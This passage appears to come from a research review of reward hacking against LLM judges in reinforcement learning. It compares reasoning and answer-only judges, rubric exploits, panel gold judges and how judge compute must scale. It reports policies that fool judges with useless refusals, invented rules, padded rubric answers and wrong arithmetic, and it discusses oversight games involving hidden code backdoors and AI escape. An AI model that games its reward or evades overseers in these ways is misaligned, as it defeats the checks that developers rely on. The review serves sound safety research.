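The advantage of giving the verdict first was most consistent with the weaker judge, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, where it held in all eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on the mistake. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. Prompting a judge for a critique is also a much weaker intervention than training it to reason over hundreds of tokens. The final grading was again done by gpt-oss-120b, so the comparison depends on the same model that a trained policy had fooled.

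### What a gold score can prove

In the notation used earlier for sampled judgments, with true quality q(y) and the random noise left out, the two judges give an answer y the scores

training score = q(y) + b_T(y)

gold score = q(y) + b_G(y)

where b_T and b_G are the two judges' biases towards that answer. Subtracting one from the other gives

training score − gold score = b_T(y) − b_G(y)

The gap between the judges' scores, which researchers use to detect overoptimization, measures only the bias that the judges do not share, because true quality cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

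Suppose a policy's answers start out worth 5 points, and both judges score them correctly. If training raises their true quality to 9, both scores rise to 9. Suppose the policy instead learns an exploit that lowers the true quality to 1 but adds 8 points to the training judge's score. If the exploit doesn't affect the gold judge's score, the scores are 9 and 1, and the gap reveals the hacking. If it adds 8 points to the gold judge's score too, both scores are 9, the same as after the real improvement.

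Comparing the training judge's scores with the gold judge's becomes a weaker test for hacking as the training judge gets better at imitating the gold judge, which is what developers want when they train a judge on gold labels. If the training judge copied the gold judge perfectly, their scores would never diverge, and a policy could write only worthless text without any overoptimization appearing in the data.

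A falling gold score is stronger evidence about quality than a rising one. The gold score could fall while quality rose only if the gold judge scored better answers lower. That can happen, but training that rewards approval from a similar judge is less likely to cause it. The evidence that policies hacked the answer-only judges is therefore fairly strong, and much stronger than the evidence that the reasoning judges succeeded.

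Gao and colleagues largely avoided this problem by defining "good" as whatever their gold reward model preferred. When researchers instead use a gold judge to decide whether a policy is useful to people, the judge's errors matter.

The only human evidence in the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues is the researchers' own reading of outputs. That was enough to recognize a needless refusal, but it would not be enough to measure how much of the earlier, slower rise in gold scores reflected better answers. Having people rate the policies would help, and there does not yet seem to be an independent replication that measures this.

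### Panels as the gold judge

Using several models from different developers makes a gold judge harder to fool. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) evaluated their policies with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the data company Scale AI. They first checked how closely the three models agreed with human graders on medical and scientific answers. The models scored between 79 and 81 on a measure where 100 is perfect agreement, about as well as human graders agree with one another. They still described the panel as a stronger reference, not ground truth.

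The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, answered medical and scientific questions. The training judge decided whether each answer met a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. One pair of runs used the weak judge GPT-4o-mini, and another used gpt-oss-120b, which had been the gold judge for Liu, Yu and colleagues.

To measure hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check:

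exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

With the weak judge, this rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained against the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained against gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end of training.

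gpt-oss-120b did well as a training judge here, although it had failed as a gold judge in the other study. The rubrics may explain part of the difference. A refusal meets few of the specific points that a good medical answer should contain, while a judge that gives one overall score has to assess whether refusing was right without such a list. The length of training may also matter, since gold scores in the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps. This comparison is rough because a step may not involve the same number of answers in both studies.

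The exploitation rate is a lower bound because it counts a credit as undeserved only if all three panel judges reject it, so an exploit that even one judge misses is not counted. If each judge independently recognized 90% of undeserved credits, the measure would count only 73% of them. The judges' errors are probably also correlated, as Kohli and Hossain and colleagues found for other panels, which would lead all three to miss some of the same exploits.

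The mistakes the panel did find suggest that the two training judges had similar weaknesses. In the 53,447 cases of undeserved credit, the judges accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

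The panel's verdict also depended on the rubric. Its members preferred the policy trained against gpt-oss-120b to the untrained model when they judged with the rubric, but *Checking the Checkers* reports that strong judges comparing the answers without one preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. These judges found the trained policy's answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A gold judge that applies the same rubric as the training judge will therefore miss whatever the rubric leaves out, however well it reasons. The judges without a rubric are also language models, so their preference is not conclusive either.

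Mahmoud and colleagues also proposed a warning signal that needs no judge. They let the policy write answers while it could see the rubric, then calculated how probable the same policy found those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average of [log p(answer | request) − log p(answer | request and rubric)]

The average is per token, and the gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy is writing much as it would if it were shown the rubric. In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. In the runs with the weak judge, a developer tracking the gap would have had reason to stop in the middle of training, while the training reward gave no reason to stop. But the main evidence for the measure is that it agrees with the panel, and it only measures whether a policy has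 absorbed the rubric, so it would not reveal a fault in the rubric.

### Gold standards that a policy cannot persuade

Tasks with known answers avoid the problem of shared bias, because a program can grade them by comparing two numbers, and confident prose doesn't affect the result. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The judges were given each problem and solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was based on how strongly they favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the solution was correct. All of them answered without reasoning first. The table shows the results for the smaller policy with three Qwen2.5 judges, on problems not used in training.

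| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted, start → step 150 | Solutions that were correct, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The larger judges were more resistant, much as Liu, Yu and colleagues found, and this time the gold standard could not have shared the judges' preferences. Wang also trained policies with rewards based on the correct answers, to see how much they could have learned. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 percentage points, so the judges' rewards had held it back. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with these perfect rewards, so its flat accuracy under the 7-billion-parameter judge does not show that the judge's rewards were at fault.

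The exploits in this experiment were ordinary wrong solutions. The largest judge accepted one that worked through a problem about drawings correctly until the last line, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A judge that redid the sum would catch this error, so longer reasoning should help a great deal. But the experiment did not include a reasoning judge, and a policy that could no longer gain from bad arithmetic might find another exploit.

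Higher accuracy against an answer key doesn't always mean that a policy has learned to solve more problems. On the training problems, the policies' sampled answers became more accurate in 11 of the 12 combinations of policy and judge. When Wang examined four of these cases, most of the gain came from the policy's random samples settling on the answers that were already most probable. Its accuracy when it always gave its most probable answer had not detectably changed. The program that checked the answers also made mistakes. Of 300 sampled solutions that it had marked wrong and the judge had accepted, it had misread the answer in 17.

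Open-ended requests have no answer key, but researchers can still study reward hacking on them by planting a known bias in the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a testbed that does this and then trains a policy against the judge. Because the researchers know which feature the bias rewards, they can look for it directly and do not need a gold judge to detect hacking. *Checking the Checkers* reports that policies exploited six of eight biases planted this way, after 68 to 478 steps, and took longer when the bias was less related to the task. An automated auditor that read the training outputs without access to the judge flagged all six runs. However, researchers chose these biases in advance, whereas the policy itself came up with the invented rules that fooled gpt-oss-120b.

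## Whether thinking, model size or training explains the protection

Raychev and colleagues ran much the same comparison as Liu, Yu and colleagues and got the opposite ranking. Their reasoning judges were more accurate than their answer-only judges on a fixed test set, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold judge rated the policy trained against the answer-only judge higher. Both studies used Qwen3 judges of similar sizes, so something besides whether the judge reasoned must have affected the results.

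### Judges of short stories

The task was creative writing. LitBench, a public dataset, pairs stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt and treats the one with more votes as better. Raychev and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of these pairs to pick the winner without reasoning, and used this model as the gold judge. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs. They then had it label about 22,000 more pairs and trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels.

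The answer-only judges learned by copying the gold judge's verdicts. The reasoning judges learned through GRPO, without any examples of good reasoning. GRPO rewarded them when the verdict at the end of their reasoning matched the gold judge's.

Each judge then provided the preferences for training a policy with online direct preference optimization (DPO). At every step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compared each pair in both orders. Training dropped the pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. For the rest, it raised the preferred story's probability relative to the other's. Most runs lasted about 460 steps.

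The gold judge compared stories from snapshots of the policies, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use. A policy with a lead of D points should win a comparison with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The table shows how far the best snapshot from the answer-only run led the best snapshot from the reasoning run.

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the answer-only run (95% interval) | Implied share of comparisons won |
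|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

The average lead was 126 points, and five of the eight intervals exclude zero. These intervals cover only uncertainty in the stored comparisons. Each figure comes from one training run per judge, and nobody knows how much a second run would differ.

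The reasoning runs were also less stable. They lost an average of 130 points between their best snapshot and their last, compared with 60 for the answer-only runs. One experiment with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge showed overoptimization in the sense of Gao and colleagues. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the policy rose by about 160 points while the gold rating fell by about 300.

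### Why a more accurate judge can train a worse policy

Raychev and colleagues also saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points in training and used each version as a reward. The judge's static accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the version from step 250 trained a better policy than the more accurate one from step 300. In *Checking the Checkers*, a judge that works through a checklist likewise trained better policies than specialized reward models that scored higher on RewardBench.

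The mathematics of DPO allows for this. For a pair of stories, let Δ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the story that the gold judge prefers, minus the same quantity for the other story. A correct verdict gives the loss −log σ(βΔ) and a wrong one gives −log σ(−βΔ), where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant that the developer sets. The gradients of the two losses differ by

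β∇Δ

The effect of an error therefore depends on the pair. Scattered errors partly cancel, as random errors do under GRPO, while errors that always favour the same kind of story add up. Static accuracy counts both kinds equally. Raychev and colleagues present this explanation as a possibility and did not measure the gradients.

### Doubts about the answer-only judges' win

A high rating from the gold judge did not guarantee varied stories. When the policy and the judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only snapshot began with the same line. Those stories also repeated lines more often than those from the matching reasoning run. A shared opening is what one would expect if the policy had found something that the gold judge rated highly, but it does not prove that the stories were bad.

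The researchers then had a different model, Qwen3-235B, make 80 comparisons between stories from the best snapshots. It showed no clear preference, choosing the answer-only policy's story 42 times. With 4B judges, that policy won 17 of 40 comparisons (43%), although the gold ratings imply about 69%. With 14B judges, it won 25 of 40 (63%), although the ratings imply 82%. The second judge also belongs to the Qwen3 family, and 40 comparisons leave a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Still, the answer-only policy's advantage was smaller in both settings than the gold ratings imply.

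Raychev and colleagues say they compared two practical ways to build a judge and did not isolate the causal effect of reasoning, because the answer-only and reasoning judges also had different training objectives.

### What could reverse the ranking

| | Raychev and colleagues | Liu, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Short stories | General requests, including essays |
| Gold judge | Qwen3-32B, answer-only, trained on Reddit votes | gpt-oss-120b, reasoning at high effort |
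| Source of the reasoning | None supplied; judges learned by GRPO alone | The gold judge's own reasoning, followed by GRPO |
| Answer-only judges | 0.6B to 14B | 1.7B to 14B |
| Reasoning judges | 0.6B to 14B | 1.7B to 8B |
| Instruction to watch for manipulation | No | Yes |
| Policy training | Online DPO, about 460 steps and 177,000 answers | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps and at least 1.2 million answers |
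| Inspection of outputs | Counts of repeated lines, plus 80 comparisons by another model | Researchers read more than 100 outputs |
| Higher gold score | Usually answer-only | Reasoning, if distilled from the gold judge |

The most informative difference is where the judges' reasoning came from. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's reasoning, policies hacked them just as they hacked answer-only judges. All the reasoning judges that Raychev and colleagues used as rewards in their main comparison were also trained without such reasoning. In both studies, then, reasoning learned only from whether verdicts were right or wrong gave little protection.

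Raychev and colleagues tried distilling reasoning from the ordinary Qwen3-32B into a 4B judge. The judge's static accuracy reached only 64.7%, compared with 60.0% without training and 83.2% with GRPO, so they chose GRPO. Their gold judge writes no reasoning, so it could not be the source. Liu, Yu and colleagues did distill reasoning from their gold judge. They add that GRPO mainly taught the distilled judges to keep to the required format, which cut malformed judgments from 5–10% to under 1%. Most of what distinguished those judges must therefore have come from the distillation.

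This suggests that the gold judge favours policies trained by judges that resemble it, which would explain both results. One gold judge reasons, and the judges that had copied its reasoning did better. With the other, which gives its verdict directly, the judges that did better were smaller models from its own family that had learned in the same way. Raychev and colleagues propose a version of this explanation but have not tested it. They suggest that as a policy's stories become less like the human ones, fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of the original Qwen3 models, and that the gold judge may share those preferences with the answer-only judges.

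*Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers a possible reply. It measures hacking by how far two judges' scores diverge over training, and notes that a fixed bias in either judge cannot create or remove a divergence because it shifts that judge's whole curve. This is true of a bias that adds the same amount to every answer, but a preference for a certain kind of opening adds almost nothing to the average score while few stories have that opening and a great deal once most of them do.

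Training length may also matter. The best answer-only snapshots for the larger models came between steps 420 and 460, just as training ended, so we don't know whether those policies would have declined later. The much longer answer-only runs of Liu, Yu and colleagues did decline. But length cannot explain everything. With a 4B reasoning judge, the gold rating of an 8B policy peaked at about step 130, whereas the gold scores of policies trained against distilled reasoning judges were still rising after 1,000 steps.

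Two other differences look less important. Raychev and colleagues used judges that compare answers, while Liu, Yu and colleagues mostly used judges that score them. But Liu, Yu and colleagues also tried comparison judges and got the same ranking as before. Stories also give a judge less to check than factual answers do, and LitBench had reported that a chain of thought can make judgments of creative writing less accurate. Yet in this study the trained reasoning judges were more accurate on human stories, and any trouble with the domain appeared only after the policy started to optimize.

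### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The easiest test would be to swap the gold judges. gpt-oss-120b could compare the saved stories, and a trained answer-only judge could rate the saved answers from the other study. The ranking should change if resemblance to the gold judge explains the results, and stay the same if one kind of judge really is harder to game. People would also have to rate a sample without knowing which judge trained each policy, since the two gold judges could share a mistake.

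Researchers could isolate the effect of thinking by training one reasoning judge, freezing it, and varying only its thinking budget, for instance between 200, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, while using it to train policies. Neither study reports such a run. They could isolate the effect of the training objective by training an answer-only judge with GRPO, which can reward a verdict without any reasoning, and comparing it with a reasoning judge trained on the same labels.

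One run per judge would not be enough, because how quickly a policy learns to exploit a judge depends heavily on the particular flaw. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used the same 27B judge model and 4B policy model throughout, and changed only the task and the feature that earned an undeserved bonus. Policies took 460 and 478 steps to exploit a bonus for praising their own answers, but only 91 and 116 steps to exploit one for using certain words.

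The bonus was the same size each time, but the features differed in how they related to good work. Over the first 60 steps, the features that policies exploited early were about as common in answers that did the task well as in answers that did not. For self-praise, the odds of appearing in a good answer were little more than half the odds of appearing in other answers. A feature that often appears in good answers spreads along with them, so the policy soon collects the bonus.

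So one judge could seem four or five times as resistant as another of the same size and with the same reasoning, just because their flaws differ. Any two judges in the Qwen3 studies probably differ in their flaws as well as in the property the researchers meant to compare.

### A stronger judge with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges by overall strength rather than by whether they reasoned. They first had several candidate judges grade the untrained policy's answers, then checked those grades against the majority decision of a panel of three frontier models. The table shows how often each candidate agreed with the panel on single criteria, and what share of all its decisions gave credit that the panel refused.

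| Candidate judge | Agreement, medical | Wrong credit, medical | Agreement, science | Wrong credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The exploitation rate climbed when policies were trained against the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, but not when they were trained against the strong one, gpt-oss-120b. The increase was not limited to small policies. In medical runs with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, so they learned more real medicine, but they exploited the judge at a similar rate.

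Training against the stronger judge still made answers worse in some ways that grading errors don't explain. The panel's models rated the answers again without the rubric, on scales from 1 to 7. After medical training against gpt-oss-120b, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics partly explain this. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether the content is true or penalize something unwanted. Listing what a good answer should mention is far easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Mahmoud and colleagues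 note that these patterns are correlations and that they did not retrain with a different mix of criteria.

The strong judge still reduced the damage. Across the four main runs, overall quality, as rated by models without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The policy also padded its answers less with the strong judge, possibly because a judge that applies the rubric strictly gives less credit for vague or half-relevant material. On medical questions, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one.

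This experiment cannot show why gpt-oss-120b was the better judge. It is a reasoning model and GPT-4o-mini is not, but they also differ in generation and training, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4o-mini's size. Even GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, wrote an explanation before each decision, because the prompt required both models to do so.

### How much to credit to thinking

A side experiment by Raychev and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of thinking in policy training. They used the original Qwen3-4B, with no extra training, as the judge in two runs, one with thinking on and one with it off. The best gold rating was 542 with thinking and 476 without, a 66-point lead that would win about 59% of comparisons. But the thinking run was rated only 414 ten steps before it reached 542, so the lead could easily be noise.

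The effort experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues is stronger evidence, although its judges differed in training as well as in how much they wrote. Thinking probably explains some of the protection, but neither study can show how much.

The separate effects of thinking and training are clearer on static tests. Liu, Yu and colleagues measured how often an 8B judge picked the same answer as the gold judge. Without extra training, thinking raised agreement from 79.8% to 85.0%. With training, agreement was 90.0% for the answer-only judge and 94.8% for the reasoning judge. Thinking therefore added about 5 points with or without training, and training added about 10. Even with 90% agreement, the answer-only judge was still severely hacked by the policy trained against it.

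Work on better reasoning judges often tests only their accuracy on fixed answers. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a judge that first picks a few criteria that matter for the case and notes possible faults, then rereads the answers with those faults in mind. It had the best average accuracy of its time on three static benchmarks. But its training rewarded only the right format and the right final verdict, much like that of the undistilled reasoning judges that policies hacked in the other two studies. The directed second reading may make this judge more robust than those were, but accuracy on fixed answers cannot establish that.

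### How much to credit to size

The evidence for size is more consistent. Raychev and colleagues fitted a straight line to the average of each run's five best gold ratings, using the logarithms of the policy's and the judge's sizes as inputs. Doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. At that rate, increasing an answer-only judge from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters would add about 620 points, far more than the 107 points by which answer-only judges beat reasoning judges on average on the same measure. An 8B reasoning judge trained a 4B policy about as well as a 4B answer-only judge did, with ratings of 1488 and 1467.

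The fit has six coefficients for only 16 runs, so it describes those runs and should not be used to forecast others. The 14B reasoning judge departs from the fit, since it trained a slightly worse policy than the 8B reasoning judge did. A higher gold rating also doesn't necessarily mean less gaming, because a larger judge may train the policy to write stories closer to the gold judge's preferences.

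In the other study, larger answer-only judges delayed the fall in gold score but didn't prevent it, and a distilled 4B judge held up longer than a 14B answer-only one. Size may also help less once a judge is already good. In the table of candidate judges, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong credit only 0.2 percentage points less often than gpt-oss-20b in both subjects, despite being about six times as large. That comparison used answers from an untrained policy, and the difference could grow once a policy optimizes against each judge.

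### How much to credit to training

Training the judge for its task had the largest measured effects. In the side experiment with Qwen3-4B judges, training raised the best gold rating from 476 to 961 for the answer-only judge and from 542 to 803 for the reasoning judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues saw an even sharper contrast between distilled and undistilled reasoning judges of the same size.

These effects are also the hardest to interpret, because in both cases the judge was trained to agree with the model that later did the rating. The Llama policy that received top scores for useless refusals was trained against a distilled judge.

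The R-Align experiments offer a partial check because they compared judges of the same size and included some tests with known answers. On those tests, rewarding a judge for its reasons as well as its verdict limited the policy's losses but did not turn them into gains. Training can also make a judge easier to game, as extra practice in checking answers probably did for one of the small reasoning judges that Lyu and colleagues tested.

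## Whether judge compute must grow as the policy is optimized harder

Every training run described so far stopped after a limited number of steps, so a judge that resisted gaming might still have been gamed with more training. This concern leads to a stronger claim, that a judge must use more compute on each answer as the policy tries more answers to keep the risk of gaming constant.

A short calculation shows when the claim holds. Suppose that a share s of the policy's samples contain a certain flaw, and that the judge accepts this flaw at a false-positive rate f. Each sample is then an accepted exploit with probability e = s × f, and the chance of at least one in N samples is

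1 − (1 − e)^N

If the policy writes the flaw once in 1,000 samples and the judge accepts it 10% of the time, then e, the chance that a given sample is an accepted exploit, is one in 10,000. The chance of at least one accepted exploit is about 1% over 100 samples, but 63% over 10,000. To keep that chance at 1% over 10,000 samples, the judge needs a false-positive rate near 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in samples requires another tenfold cut in that rate.

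### How many tokens that would take

The amount of compute the judge needs depends on how its false-positive rate falls as it thinks for longer. The table compares three assumptions about this decline for a judge that accepts the flaw 10% of the time when it uses 1,000 tokens. The model is simple, and none of its numbers come from an experiment.

| Samples | False-positive rate needed for a 1% risk | Tokens per answer if the rate falls in proportion to tokens | Tokens per answer if the rate falls tenfold per extra 1,000 | Lowest possible risk if the rate cannot fall below 1% |
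|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 3,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10,000,000 | 5,000 | over 99.9% |

At 10,000 samples, the judge's error rate must be 100 times lower. That takes 100 times as many tokens per answer if the error rate is inversely proportional to tokens, but only 2,000 more tokens if it falls tenfold with each extra 1,000. If the error rate cannot fall below 1%, the risk stays near 10% however many tokens the judge uses.

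Total judge compute grows faster than compute per sample, because the judge has to grade every sample. If compute per sample must grow in proportion to the number of samples, 100 times the samples requires 10,000 times the judge compute. A developer doing best-of-N selection can avoid much of this increase by rechecking only the highest-scoring answers, but GRPO needs a score for every answer in the group.

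The tenfold case is like requiring several independent checks to all accept the answer. If each 1,000-token check misses the flaw 10% of the time, three checks all miss it 0.1% of the time. The repeated proof checks in DeepSeekMath-V2 work this way for faults that a single check sometimes finds. The floor appears when all the checks consistently miss the same flaw.

Nobody seems to have published a curve of a judge's false-positive rate on exploits over a wide range of token budgets yet. In OpenAI's arithmetic tests, attacks succeeded less often as the model reasoned for longer, which looks most like one of the two falling curves, but the model was not grading anything. The closest result for a judge is for Claude Sonnet 4 in *Gaming the Judge*. Eight times the thinking budget removed about 40% of the extra false positives caused by invented progress, whereas proportional improvement would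 have removed 87.5%. A 40% drop is roughly what a fourth-root law would give, and under that law a hundredfold reduction would take 100 million times the tokens. Two points cannot establish such a law, and the gains became smaller or inconsistent above 8,000 tokens, which looks more like a floor. Thinking barely changed GPT-5.6's susceptibility to made-up citations, which also looks like a floor.

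### What changes when the policy learns

A single accepted exploit can decide the outcome of a best-of-N search, but rarely that of a training run. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the policy adopted a flaw only after the flaw had been rewarded hundreds of times, and only if the judge accepted it more often than the policy's ordinary answers. The judge does not need more compute as N grows, as long as its false-positive rate stays below its acceptance rate for ordinary answers.

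But on very hard problems, that limit is close to zero. Training also changes how often the policy produces each flaw. If s rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the judge's false-positive rate has to fall another hundredfold to keep e the same. The claim is therefore most convincing for best-of-N searches and for training on very hard problems.

Even there, the judge may need to improve only modestly if its errors are mild. On the best-of-N curves that Gao and colleagues fitted, going from 100 samples to 10,000 without passing the peak requires the error coefficient b to fall by only about a third.

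### Scaling the judge along with the policy

The obvious response to a stronger policy is to use a stronger judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied whether an overseer or its opponent gains more when both become more capable. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and gave each model one Elo rating as overseer and another as opponent. They compared these with a rough measure of general ability, the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

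Between a floor and a ceiling, they modelled skill at each game as a straight line in general ability. Let m_G be the slope for overseers and m_H the slope for opponents. If both models gain Δ points of general ability, the overseer's lead changes by

(m_G − m_H) × Δ

Upgrading both together therefore makes oversight safer only where the overseer's slope is steeper. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that this succeeds when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, a gap at which users would prefer the stronger model about 91% of the time.

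| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Nested oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden opponent in a group | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Both improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Overseers improve, opponents stay mostly level | 9.4% |

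Backdoor Code is the closest of these games to reward hacking, because the program has to pass its ordinary tests while hiding a fault. It is also the game in which greater capability helped opponents most. Stronger models gained because they were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked, and they were no better than weaker models at hiding the working ones.

Nested oversight succeeds only if every step does, so adding steps can lower the chance of success. If both slopes are 1 and the game favours neither side, the final model's 400-point lead carries over in full. The formula Engels and colleagues used then gives a 9% chance of success with one step and 6% with two smaller steps. If the game favours the overseer enough to cancel that lead, the chance is 50% with one step, 58% with two and 52% with four. Success rates also fell when Engels and colleagues applied the same 400-point gap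 to stronger systems.

These results are about general ability, not thinking budgets. The opponents were also instructed to be adversarial rather than trained to be through reinforcement learning. A policy that has trained against one judge for a thousand steps could be much harder to oversee than one would expect from its general ability.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) analyzes how good a judge has to be for best-of-N selection, assuming that judge scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The judge's choice then achieves a fraction ρ of the improvement that a perfect judge would get from the same samples, whatever the value of N. In this model, a fixed judge becomes less efficient than a perfect one but never harmful, so its compute doesn't have to grow. To match a perfect judge choosing from N samples, it needs roughly N^(1/ρ²)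 samples, or 10,000 instead of 10 when ρ is 0.5. That formula holds only for very large N, and in the paper's simulations it overstated the number of samples needed by a factor of 8 to 24 for small N.

This calculation differs from the earlier one in the judge's errors. The first model includes an exploit that combines a very high score with very low quality, while a joint normal distribution rules out that kind of exploit. Reddy M and Karmakar tested real judges on programs that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Two judges scored the programs without running them. The researchers then divided the true score of each judge's choice, measured by the exercises' unit tests, by that of the best program available. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, this ratio fell from 0.835 to 0.729 with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. With the stronger Claude Sonnet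 4.6, it fell only from 0.855 to 0.821, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The failures occurred even when the policy was not trying to deceive the judge. Among the 32 ordinary samples for each problem, the program that the weak judge overrated most scored an average of 0.53 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Programs written under instructions to include subtle errors did not fool the judge, but most of them were correct, so they were a poor test of deliberate deception.

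### Retraining the judge on what the policy finds

A developer can also lower the false-positive rate without using more tokens per answer by retraining the judge during the run on exploits the policy has found. This could correct errors the judge would make however long it reasoned.

Reddy M and Karmakar tested retraining the reward model during GRPO. Their policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained for 400 steps on MBPP programming problems. The reward came from a deliberately weak statistical model based on surface features of the code. In one run, they left this reward model unchanged. In two others, they refitted it every 25 steps on a tenth of the policy's recent programs, labelled by unit tests in one run and by an LLM judge in the other. A fourth run used the test results directly as the reward.

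| Source of the reward | Reward at the end | Test score at the end | Best test score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, never refitted | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Reward model, refitted on an LLM judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Reward model, refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Test results | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

With a fixed reward model, the policy ended up writing useless programs of about 17 tokens. Refitting the reward model on test results prevented this and achieved 86% of the final score from direct testing, with about a tenth as many test runs. Refitting it on the LLM judge's labels gave about two-thirds as much benefit, although those labels differed from the test results by 0.32 on average.

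These results are encouraging evidence for retraining, but each row is a single run with a small policy. Even the policy rewarded by the tests themselves finished well below its best score, so noise or unstable training probably explains part of the decline in every row. The reward model also had obvious flaws to exploit, whereas a strong reasoning judge might have blind spots that are much harder to find and label.

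How a developer uses the new labels also matters. When Reddy M and Karmakar put a record of an LLM judge's past mistakes in its prompt, its scores became less accurate. A small model trained to correct the judge's scores cut the error on selected programs from 0.35 to 0.15. But a correction based only on the judge's score, and not on the program itself, cannot change which program ranks highest. One such correction made scores more accurate on average but raised the overrating of the most deceptive programs from 0.52 to 0.76.

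Choosing which answers to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed to improve a reward model. In a small artificial programming language, 150 labels on programs that the reward model currently favoured improved it more than 1,500 labels on random programs. The advantage disappeared on real Python code. Reddy M and Karmakar ruled out two possible explanations but did not find the cause.

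Fixing one flaw may still achieve little because another can soon replace it, as Lyu and colleagues found. Continual retraining partly avoids this problem, but only if the labels reveal each new flaw before the policy has learned to rely on it. In Reddy M and Karmakar's study, the reward model's error on newly labelled programs was almost unrelated to exploitation (rank correlation 0.06), although they had hoped it would warn of growing exploitation.

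### Using checks that cannot accept a wrong answer

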